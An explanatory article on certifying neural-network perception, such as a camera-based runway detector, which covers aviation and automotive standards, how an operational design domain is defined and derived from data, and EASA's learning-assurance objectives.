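# Certifying machine-learning perception for a defined operating domain

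## What certification demands and why learned perception does not fit it

Machine-learning perception uses neural networks to find objects in data from cameras, radar or laser scanners. Such a network might locate the runway during an aircraft's approach, or the pedestrians, lane markings and other vehicles around a car. A public authority has to accept that an aircraft design meets safety rules before it enters service, and in many countries the same applies to a car model before it goes on sale. Those rules and their supporting technical standards developed around software that people write line by line. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from example data, and its developers cannot readily supply much of the evidence that certifiers expect.

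*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviewed 70 articles on artificial intelligence (AI) in aerospace and ranked the applications by how complex the method is and how serious a failure would be. A group of computer-vision tasks ranked high on both.

### What a certifier decides

An aviation authority decides whether the applicant, usually the manufacturer, has shown that an aircraft's design complies with every applicable requirement, not whether the aircraft is safe in general terms. The evidence consists of analyses of what could go wrong, test results, development plans, and records showing that the developers followed those plans.

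A regulation is a binding rule. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the central regulation on systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart with closely matching wording, CS-25.1309. A standard is a technical document that an industry committee writes, and it is not binding by itself. A means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule, and it often consists of following a standard. For section 25.1309, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes acceptable methods in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), but an applicant may propose others instead. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the FAA accepted a single industry specification as a means of compliance with 65 sections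 of its rules for small aeroplanes. A new technology therefore does not always need a new law, but it does need a method that the authority will accept.

Aviation authorities approve a design before the manufacturer may sell it. European authorities do the same for cars, in a process called type approval. Under self-certification, American car makers declare that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator can test vehicles afterwards and order recalls.

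### From hazard to test in aviation

The conventional chain of evidence starts with hazards. For a function that computes the runway's position from a camera image, engineers follow ARP4761A, the aerospace industry's guideline for safety assessment. They list the ways the function could fail (it outputs no runway, or a runway in the wrong place) and work out what each failure would do to the aircraft. The effect depends on how the output is used. A wrong position adds a little workload if it is shown as a hint to a pilot who can already see the runway, but it could destroy the aircraft if it is fed to an autopilot that is landing in fog.

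Luettig and colleagues carried out such an assessment for a neural network that recognises which device someone has plugged into an aircraft's electronics. The severity of a failure depended on which misclassification the network made. Mistaking one colour of LED for another had no safety effect, while classing a broken LED as healthy was a major failure. Mistaking some other device for an LED was catastrophic, because the system might power that device and start a fire.

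Each severity class has a limit on how often the failure may happen and a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development must be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
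| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, comes from a division that the International Federation of Airworthiness sets out. The goal is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that allowance. That is one occurrence in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, and the FAA treats meeting the figures as some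 evidence of compliance, but not necessarily sufficient evidence.

Engineers can use service records to estimate how often a valve or circuit fails. Software does not wear out; it fails when a particular input triggers a mistake in its requirements, design or code. Testing alone cannot show that such failures are rare enough. Assuming a constant failure rate, a developer would need about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence. The FAA adds that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all of its states. It therefore accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for preventing errors and finding those that occur. Software is assigned an assurance level instead of a failure rate, and no level of DO-178C, the software standard, implies a numerical rate.

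Engineers next follow ARP4754B, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, to design the system, write its requirements, and pass requirements and assurance levels down to individual items of hardware and software. Under DO-178C, software developers then refine high-level requirements into low-level ones detailed enough to code from directly. Every line of code must trace to a requirement and every requirement to code, a principle that *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) treats as the core of the standard. Tracing exposes code that serves no requirement and requirements that the programmers forgot to implement.

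Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests ran. Level D requires no structural coverage. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

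Road vehicles have a parallel chain in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. Together these ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. Each hazard leads to a safety goal, then to requirements for the system, hardware and software, and then to code and tests. The recommended coverage measures get stricter as the level rises. At ASIL D, the standard's target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For software, as in aviation, the level sets how rigorous the process must be, not a failure rate. ISO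 26262 covers only hazards that arise when equipment malfunctions, a limit that matters a great deal for perception.

### How developers build and score a perception network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. The input image is a set of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. For a detection task, the output is a set of boxes around supposed objects, each with a confidence score. A network can have millions of weights, and no engineer chooses them individually.

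Training chooses them. People collect images and mark the objects in them, and a program repeatedly runs the network on this training data, compares its boxes with the marked ones, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Developers use a separate set of images, the validation data, to compare versions of the network and choose settings such as its size. They hold back the test data until the end, so that it can give a fair estimate of performance on images that played no part in training or selection. (Aviation engineers use "validation" in another sense: checking that the requirements themselves are correct and complete.)

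A box counts as a detection if it overlaps the marked object closely enough. An object without a matching box is a missed detection, and a box without a matching object is a false alarm. Recall is the share of real objects that the network detected, and precision is the share of its boxes that were right. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 runways and the network outputs 980 boxes, of which 950 match a runway. It has missed 50 runways, so its recall is 950/1,000, or 95%. It has raised 30 false alarms, so its precision is 950/980, or about 97%. Developers can trade recall against precision by changing the confidence threshold, the score above which a box counts. A lower threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms.

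These figures cannot be converted directly into the failure rates in the table above. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 5% miss rate means 1,800 misses for each hour that the runway is in view. One miss may be harmless if the system detects the runway in the next image, but twenty in a row may not be. Misses tend to come in runs because successive images show nearly the same scene in the same light.

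### Where the chain breaks

"Detect the runway" is a usable high-level requirement, and engineers can make it more precise by adding a distance and a minimum recall. DO-178C then expects more detailed requirements that a programmer can turn into code, and these are hard to write for a runway. An engineer might describe a runway as a long dark strip with white markings and converging edges, but snow hides the markings, rain changes the colour, and a road can match the description. If engineers could write a complete description, they would have little reason to use a neural network. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, give pedestrian detection as an example of a problem that is difficult to specify.

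Even a perfect description would not determine the weights. A network's source code is mostly generic multiplication and addition, and the same code could find runways or faces. Everything specific to runways is in the weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a conference paper from September 2025, that humans cannot interpret those weights well enough to link them to requirements. A developer can trace each line of code to a requirement such as "multiply the inputs by the weights" and learn nothing about whether the network will find a runway.

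Engineers need a statement of the task that is independent of the training data, so that they can check the data against it. Gabreau and colleagues raise the possibility that the data could serve as the missing specification, and the data do carry part of what the developers intend. But if the images define correct behaviour, nobody can call a poor set of images wrong. A set without any wet runways, for example, would specify a function that need not work on wet runways.

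Structural coverage fails for a different reason. In conventional software, different behaviours usually occupy different branches of the code, so an unexecuted branch leaves a behaviour untested. A network runs every image through essentially the same arithmetic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. A developer could reach 100% with one photograph of a runway on a clear day and still have no evidence of how the network performs in fog.

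DO-178C works well for implementing a trained network in onboard software, because the finished network gives programmers a precise design. But even if the software reproduces the network exactly and the hardware is healthy, the network may still miss a runway when the sun is low, with no coding error to find or broken part to replace. The conventional chain treats a software failure as a mistake that a good enough process would have removed, whereas a trained network normally produces some rate of wrong outputs. In road vehicles, such a hazardous limit in a function that works as built is called a functional insufficiency.

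Randomness is sometimes blamed for all this, and I think wrongly.

A perception network whose weights no longer change gives the same output for the same image, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. It is hard to certify because a correct result on one image does not guarantee a correct result on the next. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the output of such systems as "non-deterministic by design", which would defeat any test that relies on repeating an input and getting the same result. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue instead that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable and that a model responds consistently to similar inputs. They are right about repetition when the weights are fixed.

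The mismatch between learned perception and certification standards is also smaller at low criticality levels. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examined networks that stop learning before they enter service, and found that standard methods could meet every applicable objective at level D, given certain assumptions about how developers divide up the work. At that level, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a check of source code against low-level requirements, so most of the objectives that cause the most trouble do not apply. The result is of little help for a runway detector that could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure.

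### The industry's diagnosis and the regulators' substitute

The aviation industry reached a similar view of its own standards. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint group on AI, which grew to more than 500 engineers and included staff from the FAA and EASA. The group published its statement of concerns in spring 2021 as both SAE International's AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE's ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). EUROCAE describes the document as an analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

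According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. Its concerns include specifications that come from data, gaps in training data, unintended behaviour that ordinary verification is unlikely to reveal, and the difficulty of combining statistical outputs with conventional systems. The group planned to keep the existing system-level standards above the network and the software and hardware standards below it, and to add a new machine-learning standard in between. In early 2021 it expected to issue that standard in 2022, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development.

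Regulators have turned to evidence tied to an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which a network has to work. A developer cannot derive the network's weights from a requirement, but can define the ODD, collect data that represent it, and measure performance across it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA defines a model's intended behaviour as its output for inputs inside the ODD, and expects the developer's data to cover the valid inputs. EASA asks for data suited to the intended domain as part of learning assurance, its set of activities for building confidence in a trained component.

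In an early American example of such evidence, Collins Aerospace gave the FAA material on a small neural network it had built to recommend a cruising altitude to pilots. The material described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the results of tests against the requirements. The FAA agreed to a method of compliance on that basis. The function was advisory and was assigned level D. The network replaced an existing algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers could use that algorithm's outputs as the correct answers when checking the network. A runway detector has no such algorithm to compare against, so people have to supply the correct answers by labelling images.

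## What an operational design domain must specify

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry. SAE International's J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". The British standards body BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the definition and its examples: restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

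The developer chooses these conditions, and J3016 sets no limit on the choice. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British transport technology centre Connected Places Catapult, proposed a limit for cars that drive with no human ready to take over. Leaving the ODD could be dangerous in such a car, so the ODD should contain only conditions that are predictable before the car commits to entering them. Urban roads in daylight meet this requirement, but a motorway ODD that excludes being overtaken does not, because another driver may overtake at any moment.

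### Terms that are easy to confuse with the ODD

The international standard *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, meaning the real conditions in the place where people expect to use the system. If a city wants driverless shuttles on streets that get snow every January, and a manufacturer offers a shuttle whose ODD ends at light rain, the snow is part of the target domain but outside the ODD. ISO states that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, but also that one can generally expect the ODD to cover the whole target domain. These statements are consistent if full coverage is the goal and a gap is usual in practice. Where there is a gap, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

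ISO uses "operational domain" for any set of operating conditions, real or simulated. EASA uses it for the conditions in which the whole AI-based system must work, and keeps "ODD" for the learned component inside that system, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. A car's ODD therefore corresponds to an aircraft system's operational domain (OD).

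A use case is the purpose a system serves. ASAM, an industry association for measurement and automation standards, gives a low-speed shuttle and a motorway chauffeur as examples. The shuttle's ODD might include fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and the chauffeur's might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry weather. Another manufacturer could serve the same motorway use case with an ODD that includes rain.

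An operational design domain (ODD) is distinct from the distribution of the training data, which describes how often each condition appears in the images the developer collected. An ODD may include wet runways even if only three in 100,000 training images show one.

### What the road-vehicle standards require

ISO 34503 applies mainly to systems that drive themselves within limits (levels 3 and 4 on SAE's scale). It sorts the attributes of an ODD into three groups:

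- Scenery elements are things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions, signs and the road surface.
- Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each group divides into finer attributes, and the developer must supply an objective measurement for every attribute used, such as less than 2.5 mm per hour for "light rain". If the developer names only a general attribute, such as rainfall, the ODD includes everything under it, even a downpour, so a short description can cover more than the developer intended. Developers must also state how attributes depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only up to 40 km/h in rain.

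Under ISO 34503, the manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain. The standard contains no test procedures for the domain's attributes and no requirements for monitoring them. Following it shows that the manufacturer described the domain in an orderly way, but not that the vehicle can handle the conditions described.

Much of this came from a British specification, PAS 1883. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) presents it as a minimum hierarchical taxonomy for safe deployment. After ISO 34503 was published, BSI removed the superseded parts of PAS 1883 and turned it into a guide to applying the international standard, according to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025).

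A developer can define an ODD restrictively, by listing what is allowed and excluding everything else, or permissively, by listing what is forbidden and allowing everything else. Connected Places Catapult found that the two forms differ most over conditions that the vocabulary has no word for. A restrictive definition excludes such a condition from the ODD, while a permissive one leaves its status undefined. The restrictive form fits J3016 better here, since nobody specifically designs a system for a condition they did not foresee.

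Both permissive and restrictive definitions can fail when the vocabulary changes. If a new edition adds an attribute for electric scooters, for example, an old permissive definition will allow them even though nobody designed for them. An old restrictive definition will exclude them, so a program that uses it to pick test scenarios will skip every scenario with a scooter, even if the vehicle meets scooters on the road. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommended tying each ODD to one version of the vocabulary. It also expected real definitions to mix the two forms, as in "rural roads except motorways".

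ISO's standard supplies the attributes and the rules for combining them, and ASAM's OpenODD adds a common file format. In 2023 the standard described OpenODD as still in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenODD as based on YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. With a machine-readable ODD, the same file can be used to select test scenarios, plan routes and check current conditions against the limits. A common format makes two manufacturers' ODDs easier to compare, but it does not ensure that either includes every attribute it needs.

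### Aviation's second ODD

Aircraft engineers have long written down operating conditions, such as the flight envelope, which gives the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work properly. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) extended this practice to learned components in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Their approach contributes to the machine-learning standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing.

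Kaakai and colleagues derive each part's operating conditions from the system's, as engineers already do with requirements. The system has an OD, and the learned component's ODD is the portion of that OD in which the component has to work. The component consists of one or more trained models and the processing of their inputs and outputs. Each model can have its own ODD, which may be narrower than the component's or, to make the model more robust, wider than the system's OD.

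The description lists parameters, their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often the values occur. It covers the surroundings, the aircraft's own motion and the health of the system, such as whether the component must still work after a sensor fails.

One worked example is a component used during takeoff. Its ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The rest of the component must prevent inputs with lower altitudes from reaching the model. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the developers didn't mean to exclude these aircraft, they missed a requirement and may discover the omission only once the component is in service.

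Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data a model can receive into classes. The examples below are for the takeoff model, whose range is Mach 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case, feasible | Several parameters at their limits, within the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
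| Corner case, infeasible | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | A data error that looks like a valid point | The same outlier, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it if the developers had included a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

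(The paper's formal definition of a corner case asks for "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case as well. Its flight-envelope example speaks of two or more, as the table does.)

Novelties are the most troublesome class. In the example, the developers left out air temperature, which affects the Mach number, so in warm air the model gives a response suited to a different speed. Altitude and Mach number are both within limits, so checking them does not reveal the problem. Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring in flight may never catch such data, because developers who knew which quantity to watch would have made it a parameter. A range check on the output may catch some bad results, but the main defence is a thorough search for parameters during development.

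### From the concept of operations to the component's ODD

EASA asks developers for an OD and a component ODD but does not prescribe a method for writing them. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a five-step method. Developers begin with a concept of operations, which describes who uses the system, for what tasks and in what scenarios, including scenarios that exceed its limits. From this they write the OD as a table of included and excluded conditions, using ISO's three groups. Next they break the system into functions and decide which ones a learned component will perform. Then they derive that component's ODD, and finally choose the model's inputs and architecture.

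Developers derive the ODD from the OD by going through its attributes one by one, keeping those that matter for the component's function, and expressing them in terms of what the component can perceive. Werner and colleagues illustrate this with a collision-avoidance system that receives aircraft positions by radio. Its OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The component that gives vertical advice responds only to the difference in altitude between two aircraft, so the ODD uses that difference instead of absolute altitude. The developers calculate the largest difference from the fastest climb or descent and the longest warning time.

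The component's table has two extra columns. One gives the expected distribution of each attribute, because statistical claims about a model hold only for data from the same distribution as the data used to support them. The other lists the sensor that supplies the value. Experts then review the table for missing attributes and wrong ranges. The method makes each row traceable, but Werner and colleagues concede that some of the sorting depends on the developers' judgment. Their test case is also easier than camera-based perception, because its inputs are already numbers such as speed and altitude.

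### A camera that looks for the runway

Suppose an airliner's camera feeds a neural network that marks the runway on the pilots' display during a daytime approach. The example specification below shows which parts are difficult to specify. Its limits are invented, and a real applicant would have to justify each one.

| Attribute | Measured as | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
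| Visibility | Visibility reported at the airport | 1 to 3 km | 3 to 5 km | 5 to 10 km | 10 km or more |
| Sun position | Height above the horizon and angle from the landing direction | 45° or higher | 15° to 45° high | Under 15° high, more than 30° to the side or behind | Under 15° high, within 30° of straight ahead |
| Precipitation | Millimetres of water per hour | None | Rain, under 2.5 | Rain, 2.5 to 10 | Snow, under 1 |
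| Runway surface | Water depth or snow cover | Dry | Wet, under 3 mm | Standing water, 3 to 10 mm | Snow on up to a quarter of the surface |
| Distance | From the camera to the start of the runway | 4 to 6 km | 2 to 4 km | 1 to 2 km | 0.5 to 1 km |

A value on the boundary between two bands belongs to the higher band. The definition is restrictive, so anything it does not include is outside the ODD, such as night, hail and visibility below 1 km. The camera model, the 3° descent path and a paved runway 45 m wide with standard markings stay fixed. A cell combines one band from each row, and developers can later count cells to measure how much of the ODD their data cover.

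The table alone includes some impossible tasks, such as spotting a runway 5 km away by camera when visibility is 2 km. The ODD therefore also needs a rule that the distance to the runway must not exceed the visibility. Kaakai and colleagues note more generally that an ODD is often only part of the region its ranges define.

Distance determines the runway's size in the image only if the runway's width is fixed. If the image is 4,000 pixels wide and spans 60°, a 45 m wide runway covers about 26 pixels at 6 km and about 310 pixels at 500 m. A 15 m wide runway also covers about 26 pixels at 2 km. If the aircraft will use runways of different widths, width needs its own row.

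### Hard cases for the runway camera

Suppose workers have resurfaced half the runway, leaving one side nearly black and the other pale grey. All five attributes are within their limits, and the markings are standard. On a strictly restrictive reading, the two-coloured surface is outside the ODD because nobody listed it, but that reading would exclude every real approach, since each has some unlisted feature, such as the colour of the grass. Werner and colleagues instead have developers assume that unlisted attributes have no effect on the system, and then check that assumption. This is more workable, but the check is hard to finish because nobody can test every feature missing from a list. If the two-coloured surface does confuse the network, it is a novelty in Kaakai and colleagues' sense, and the aircraft gets no warning. Connected Places Catapult suggested adding an entry called "other"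 to each level of the vocabulary, so that a developer must explicitly include or exclude whatever has no name. This makes the ODD's scope clear on paper, but still gives the aircraft no way to recognise an unnamed feature when it appears.

Glare is a different kind of problem because the developers listed both conditions that produce it. The network may tolerate a low sun straight ahead over a dry runway, or a wet runway at noon, but a low sun on a wet runway can hide the markings in a bright reflection. In the tables that Werner and colleagues propose, an included value applies in combination with every other included value, so the developers have claimed that the network works in glare. They can keep the combination and prove that claim, or exclude it with a conditional rule of the kind that ISO allows. If they exclude it, pilots landing towards the sunset after rain would lose the function.

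A conditional rule can also cause errors when developers use it to sort recordings. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of a car that may not turn right at roundabouts. If labels apply to a whole recording, a search will wrongly reject a drive in which the car turned right at an ordinary junction and left at a roundabout. A flight that took off from a wet runway and landed on a dry one, into a low sun, would be labelled with both "wet runway" and "low sun", even though its camera never recorded the sun's glare off a wet runway. Labelling each image separately avoids these errors.

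The aircraft cannot measure some conditions that are easy to state. A standard camera cannot detect whether the water on a runway 4 km away is 2 mm or 4 mm deep, so the pilots depend on the airport's report, which may be out of date by the time they arrive. ISO says that developers must define attributes so that a vehicle can detect whether it is still inside its ODD. Werner and colleagues would keep an unmeasurable attribute in the component's ODD anyway, because the developers need it when they collect training data. The developers can send someone to measure the water while the camera records, even if nobody will do so in service.

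I would side with Werner and colleagues on what belongs in the ODD, since deleting the row would not dry the runway. 

The operator still needs a way to apply the limit, such as a rule that treats any report of standing water as the deepest case. The limit could instead describe weather by its effect, such as loss of image contrast, an option that Connected Places Catapult discusses in general terms. This is closer to the network's input, but the same rain affects different sensors differently, so the limit would hold only for the camera used to set it.

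The boundary can also move while the aircraft is flying towards it. At 70 m per second, the aircraft covers the stretch from 6 km to 500 m in about 80 seconds. If visibility is 4 km, the aircraft starts outside the ODD and enters it 4 km from the runway. If a shower then cuts visibility to 2 km when the aircraft is 2.5 km away, the aircraft is outside the ODD again, about 36 seconds from the runway. ISO permits limits with a time element, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes, but two minutes is longer than this whole approach. ISO also requires a vehicle to foresee the boundary early enough to hand over control or reach a safe state. For the runway camera, the developer could require more visibility at the start of the approach than the network needs, and have the display remove the runway marking when conditions drop below the limit, though detecting that drop is a separate engineering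 problem.

### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, also at DLR, propose to derive an ODD from data that an operator has already collected. Each recorded state, such as one combination of speeds and altitudes, becomes a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Around each point *i* the method places a bell-shaped function, αᵢ = exp(−d²/2), where *d* is the distance from that point measured in units of the bell's width. Points with close neighbours get wide bells and isolated points get narrow ones. The method then combines all *N* functions into a single score:

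α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

A condition one width away from a single recorded point scores about 0.61, and a condition one width away from two points scores about 0.85. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold using recorded states they held back, so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of such states. If they know of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bell curves until those conditions score low enough.

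The result can follow curved boundaries and leave holes, which a simple outline around the data cannot. In one experiment on collision-avoidance data, the researchers cut a region out of the ODD. The smallest convex shape around the remaining points wrongly admitted 55% of test points from that region. The new method admitted 4%, and about 0.6% after they marked the region as forbidden.

The derived ODDs were also compared with known ones for the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system, using about 622,000 and 386,000 recorded states respectively. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of valid recorded states, the method included only 59% of the test points inside the known vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recorded states did not cover large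 parts of the known domain, so the method left those parts out.

For a certifier, the more serious limit is that the method finds where data are plentiful rather than where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD includes dangerous conditions if they appear among the accepted records, and omits valid conditions that nobody recorded. Someone must also decide beforehand which records are acceptable. The researchers did not test what happens when some of those labels are wrong, or when operation differs from what was recorded.

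The method also requires a list of attributes in advance. Applied to the runway camera, it could show that hardly any of the recorded approaches have a low sun over a wet runway, but not that a half-resurfaced runway matters if no one had recorded the surface colour. Christensen and colleagues present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge and as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

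## Learning assurance in aviation

A written ODD specifies where a network has to work, and learning assurance is EASA's method for producing evidence for a certifier that the network works there. EASA set out the method in a 283-page Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, 2024), which builds on a first version from December 2021.

Under the paper's definition of learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, developers must take planned and systematic actions to find and correct errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component "satisfies the applicable requirements at a specified level of performance", with enough generalisation and robustness. Generalisation means performing well on inputs not used in training, and robustness means continuing to perform when the input is disturbed or conditions are adverse.

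Learning assurance differs from software assurance in that its definition refers to a specified level of performance. A trained network normally gets some inputs wrong, so the certifier also has to judge whether its error rate is acceptable. The definition gives no minimum figure, so the level comes from the component's requirements, which engineers derive from the safety assessment of the whole system.

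### AI levels and assurance levels

EASA assigns AI applications to levels by how the AI and the human share the work. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as AI that helps people acquire information, analyse it or make decisions. At Level 2, the system takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. A camera system that outlines the runway on a display for a pilot flying by hand would be Level 1. If the system steered towards the runway while the pilot supervised, it would be Level 2.

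The AI level is separate from the development assurance level, which depends on how severe a failure would be. A Level 1 display can still contribute to a serious accident if the pilot relies on a wrong marking. EASA scales its objectives to both, so a developer needs to settle the pilot's role and the safety assessment before working out which objectives apply.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only learned components that contain no items at assurance level A or B and that are trained offline by supervised learning, meaning on labelled examples before the product enters service. Developers also cannot get a lower assurance level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. EASA will therefore not initially accept a network that guides an automatic landing in fog, where an error could destroy the aircraft.

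### What the developer hands over at each step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements to code, and the right arm runs up through tests to the finished system. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. The first half of the W runs down from the component's requirements to the data and training, then up to a verified trained model. The second half runs down to the onboard software and hardware, then up to tests of the complete system.

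The table uses EASA's objective codes, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them. DM stands for data management and LM for learning management.

| Step | What the developer hands over | For the runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | Component requirements and ODD | Required recall, and limits on visibility, sun position and distance |
| Prepare the data | Data quality requirements, the data sets and the results of checking them (DM-07, DM-08) | Labelled approaches, with evidence that they suit the ODD |
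| Plan the training | Performance metrics (LM-02) and a description of the training environment (LM-03) | How to count a missed runway, and which software libraries were used |
| Verify the trained model | Results on independent data (LM-02, LM-05), generalisation bounds (LM-04), robustness evidence | Recall on approaches held back from training, and with noise added |
| Implement it | A record of every change made for the onboard computer, with evidence that behaviour did not degrade (LM-06) | Comparison of the trained and onboard versions on the same images |
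| Integrate it | Verification of the component within the aircraft system | Tests with the real camera, computer and display |

Werner and colleagues note that EASA treats the ODD as "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". The developer specifies how complete and accurate the data must be and how correct the labels must be, then checks the data against those requirements. Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If only three landings in 100,000 take place on a wet runway, a data set with three wet runways in 100,000 images is representative, but three images are far too few to show that the network works on wet runways. The developer can add thousands of images of wet runways, but must then correct for the changed proportions when estimating average performance in service.

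Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, read EASA's guidelines as requiring "complete coverage" of the component's ODD, with proof that "no critical gaps exist within defined operational boundaries". They argue that providing such proof is difficult with existing methods when an ODD has many parameters. Their reading rules out only critical gaps, so a developer may leave a gap after showing that it is harmless. For the runway camera, a lack of images with light snow might be harmless if the network performs well in heavier snow, but the developer would have to show this.

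To help with these objectives, EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project on machine-learning approval. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the first task covered data completeness, representativeness and corner cases, and produced a grid for choosing methods to check them. A developer still has to justify the chosen method for the particular application. The project also studied generalisation and robustness.

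### Evidence about the model

Developers must identify the computers and software libraries they used for training. If they want certification credit for the training process itself, they must also qualify its tools, which means showing that the tools can be trusted for that purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers developers to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model, whose weights no longer change. This is sensible because a fault in a training library does no harm if the resulting network passes adequate tests, though it makes those tests more important.

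The tests must support a claim about how the network will perform on images it was not tested on. EASA asks for quantified generalisation bounds, meaning limits on how much worse the network could perform across its intended inputs than it did on the available data. Applicants usually combine tests on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis.

Robustness evidence covers both small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and adverse conditions. A runway camera that detects the runway in one image should still detect it when a few pixels change. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) says EASA demands stable and robust behaviour across the entire ODD, including edge and corner cases. It adds that statistical testing alone cannot provide this because no finite test set covers every possible input.

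One response is formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that no input within a stated range can make the network break a stated rule. Researchers used the Reluplex solver to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Those networks take a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so engineers can write rules like "if the other aircraft is far away, do not advise a turn". Engineers cannot write an equivalent rule for the runway camera because they cannot completely describe a runway. Formal methods can still prove narrower claims, for example that brightening one image by up to 5% does not stop the network from detecting the runway.

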